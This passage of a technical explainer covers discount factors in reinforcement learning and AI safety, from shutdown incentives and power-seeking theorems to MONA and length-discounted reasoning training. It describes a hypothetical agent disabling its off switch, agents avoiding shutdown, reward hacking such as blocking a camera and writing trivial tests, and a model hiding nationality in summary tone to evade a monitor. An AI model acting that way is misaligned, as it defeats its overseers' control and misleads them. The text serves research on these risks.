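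At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward from the initial state is at most 0.09, so with a tolerance of 0.1, a controller that never earns any reward counts as nearly optimal. From the working state, the best possible value is 10, and a controller within 0.1 of it must keep working for at least 44 steps before it returns. Checking every state in this way also exposes failures whose discounted effect is negligible from the initial state. It does not help if a failure is already unavoidable by the time its discounted effect exceeds the tolerance, which is another reason to enforce safety separately.

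If every action carries some risk, no controller can guarantee zero failures, so the designer must accept some probability of failure over a stated lifetime. If the algorithm can handle only discounted costs, the stricter limit of Mestres and colleagues keeps the true probability of failure below the accepted one.

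## Short and long horizons in trained AI agents

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a longer horizon makes a trained agent safer. Raising the discount factor γ gives more weight both to delayed harm, such as a server crash long after a skipped cleanup, and to whatever the agent can gain by still running later. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operator will switch it off at step 100 unless it disables the switch now, which would lose it 20 in reward. The rewards from step 100 onwards are worth γ^100/(1 − γ), which is 0.0003 at γ = 0.9, 37 at 0.99 and 905 at 0.999. Disabling the switch increases the agent's total discounted reward if γ exceeds about 0.987, even though the reward function does not refer to the switch.

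### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how common such incentives are across reward functions. A simplified version of their main example has four states that matter. The agent can shut down permanently or enter a lobby, where it can stay forever or move permanently to one of two rooms. Each state has its own reward per step. If shutdown has a reward of 0.6, one room has a reward of 1 and the other two states have 0, shutdown is optimal for γ below 0.6. Above 0.6, going to the rewarded room is optimal, despite the unrewarded step in the lobby.

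Suppose the four rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let l be the lobby's reward and m the better room's. The normalised value of entering the lobby is l + γ · max(m − l, 0), which averages 1/2 + γ/4, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/4. The table also gives this probability for more rooms.

| Places to stay, including the lobby | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
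|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the two possible next states, so the rooms make no difference. As γ approaches 1, shutdown is optimal only if it has the highest reward of all. A short horizon limits the effect of adding rooms. However many there are, the probability that shutdown is optimal stays above (1 − γ)/2, because the agent must spend its first step in the lobby before it can reach a room.

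Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of

(1 − γ)/γ · (V(s) − R(s))

where V(s) is the optimal value of the state and R(s) is its own reward, which the agent can no longer influence. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the lobby has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. Neither number depends on γ. What changes with γ is how often going to the more powerful state is optimal.

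Their first general result holds for every γ. It applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, up to a relabeling of states. Here, staying in the lobby is a copy of staying shut down. For any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to rearrange its rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other action.

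Larger environments rarely have such exact copies, but for average rewards (the limit γ → 1), Turner and colleagues need to compare only the loops in which an agent can end up. They prove that optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state forever, so these policies tend to avoid shutdown, which is such a state. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score.

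"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, without proving it, that at γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, such an action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for most of them it is a detour.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

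Developers do not pick reward functions at random, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Thorstad (2026) emphasises the first point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent acts on its own rewards, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do if those rewards were shuffled among the states.

Thorstad also shows that the result of counting states depends on how one models shutdown. An alternative model replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With 100 such states and three states outside Dreamland where the agent can stay, continuing to run is optimal for only about 3 per cent of reward functions as γ approaches 1. Either developers can keep agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same.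 In the second case, counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do about shutdown. Thorstad adds that keeping options open is still far from disempowering humanity.

These objections weaken the claim that most agents would resist shutdown, but they do not affect the calculation with the off switch, where the agent does earn a reward at every step. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent's response to shutdown explicitly depends on its goals. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent prevents shutdown if it expects to do better by staying in operation and causes shutdown if it expects to do better by being shut down.

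Turner later came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace the assumption of optimality with a weaker condition, which is roughly that changing a decision procedure's parameters, such as its rewards, can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. Many procedures that are far from optimal meet this condition.

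Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this result to training. Many goals can fit the same training behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the end may have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one of the compatible goals at random. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue to states it never saw in training.

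In the model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of these states makes the agent continue instead, provided the discounted number of visits to that state exceeds 1. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

A higher γ increases n. If the agent first reaches a state at step d and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). This number exceeds 1 for d up to 22 at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99. If there is one such state at every distance, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown from 22/23 to 459/460.

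Of the simplifying assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list, the most important is that the goal is chosen at random. If training favours some compatible goals over others, counting them does not give probabilities. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that prediction is also limited because, in many situations, an agent's options cannot be usefully ranked by power. It suggests that the theorems are likely to be more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

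Krakovna and Kramar also use a single γ for both training and the goal the agent learns. In practice the two horizons can differ, because the γ in the training objective determines which behaviour training rewards but does not limit how far ahead the trained model can plan. Ordinary language-model pretraining, for example, scores one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet the resulting models write coherent paragraphs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable policies will probably learn broadly scoped goals, and may behave well only while they expect supervisors to penalise misbehaviour.

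### Optimising one step at a time

If long horizons create unwanted incentives, one response is to remove them from training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

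where approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not count, which is the same as setting γ = 0. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of the individual steps in advance.

Their simplest environment is a grid on which an agent must push a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can earn the reward twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. Suppose the honest route scores at step 5, and the hack scores at steps 11 and 17. Ignoring a small penalty per step, the hack is worth more when γ^6 + γ^12 > 1, which means γ > 0.923. At γ = 0, neither plan has any value until a box is next to the hole, so the agent needs the overseer's approval to learn anything useful.

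Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent optimises over. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended when it optimised a single step and used the hack when it optimised over long horizons. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons let it do so without the hack.

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In the first of these environments, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.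 The model began with a prompt telling it to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved these problems too well for training to show much improvement.

The second task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio very low, but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher's finances needed "careful consideration". Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this model's score. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and it was about the best possible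 without using nationality.

In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The hidden code returned because the frozen copy responded to the summary's tone. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

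However, an agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. Their experiments do not measure how much this limitation would reduce performance on realistic tasks. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too low-stakes to justify the loss, and recommended it for later systems whose hacks people might not detect.

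They also describe a compromise that counts the rewards of the next M steps and relies on approval for the rest. Unlike a discount factor, this keeps nearby rewards close to full weight while excluding distant ones. When M is above 1, the exclusion is incomplete, because a reward just beyond the current window still affects the actions the agent will take a few steps later, within that window.

### Long-term incentives at γ = 0

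Setting γ = 0 in the learning algorithm does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

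Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent with γ above 0.5 should therefore cooperate, and one with γ = 0 should defect. A simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 did learn to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Agents that cooperate with their future selves tend to have higher rewards when the outer loop compares them, so their parameters spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though every learner still had γ = 0.

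Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, so the outer loop was not the only cause of cooperation. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperation, worth 0, and defecting after defection, worth −0.5. This correlation can make cooperation look as good as defection, even though defection is better after either previous move.

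As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger changes in the users' interests.

These environments are tiny and date from 2020, but the same mechanism applies to MONA. If a developer trains several models one step at a time and keeps the one whose projects turned out best after a month, the selection favours behaviour that produces good results over a month. The horizon of the whole process then also depends on the choices the developer makes between training runs.

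### Discounting in language-model training

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, a step is usually one token, and the model often receives a single reward at the end for a correct answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The total reward is finite even without discounting because every response has a maximum length. *TPPO* (October 2026), a method for training reasoning models, also uses γ = 1 in its main experiments.

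*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that the purpose is to avoid penalising long responses. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would be worth 0.00004, so a model would do better to guess immediately.

Many of these training methods have a second parameter, λ, and lowering it makes them rely more on estimates of the final reward. A separate network makes a new estimate after each token. The method credits a token with the change in the estimate right after it, plus later changes, weighting a change ℓ tokens further on by λ^ℓ. If the estimates were exact, λ would not affect the average credit. Although λ resembles a discount factor, it leaves the final reward at full weight in the objective.

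When researchers do use γ below 1, it matters which rewards they discount. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. A low factor worked better for the repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the repeated tokens, but a higher factor worked better for the correctness reward. Lowering the correctness factor made the model switch approaches more often and quickly give up on those that did not lead straight to an answer.

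Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting deliberately to shorten reasoning. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of a successful response. For γ close to 1, the discounted value is approximately

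p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

so accuracy comes first, and length decides between equally accurate policies. For a finite set of policies, Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest successful responses.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model can reach 90 per cent accuracy with 500 reasoning tokens or 92 per cent with 1,000. It should use the longer reasoning only if γ^500 exceeds 0.90/0.92, which requires γ above 0.99996, an effective horizon of about 23,000 tokens. The choice between the risky action and the safe route involves the same trade-off, with the longer reasoning corresponding to the safe route.

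Ayoub and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
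| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became shorter in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy. This partly reflects how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. Among the discounted runs that at least matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, they reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, setting γ too low reduced accuracy. They also limited how fast the policy could change, since a model under strong pressure to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

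### Agents that outlast their training episodes

With γ = 1, every step of a training episode has full weight and anything after the episode has none, so the episode's length sets the horizon. If an agent training on hour-long tasks skips a cleanup, causing a crash the next day, the crash does not affect its reward. Raising γ cannot help, since it is already 1. To make the crash count, the developer has to lengthen the episode, penalise skipped cleanups directly, or use an overseer who withholds approval when they foresee the problem.

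After training, γ plays no role in a language model's operation. The model produces each token from the preceding text, without computing a discounted sum. An agent that manages a server for months may work through thousands of separate sessions connected only by its notes. How far ahead it plans depends on its instructions, its notes and habits from training. The unit of time is also unclear, because a step could be a token, a command or a session.

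An engineer could still estimate a discount factor from the agent's choices. If the agent is indifferent between finishing one job now and finishing two after 100 steps, it acts as though γ were 0.993. But if it is also indifferent between one job now and three after 1,000 steps, γ would have to be 0.9989. No single discount factor then describes the agent, and like a controller with weights of 1/(i + 1), it may abandon its plans partway through.
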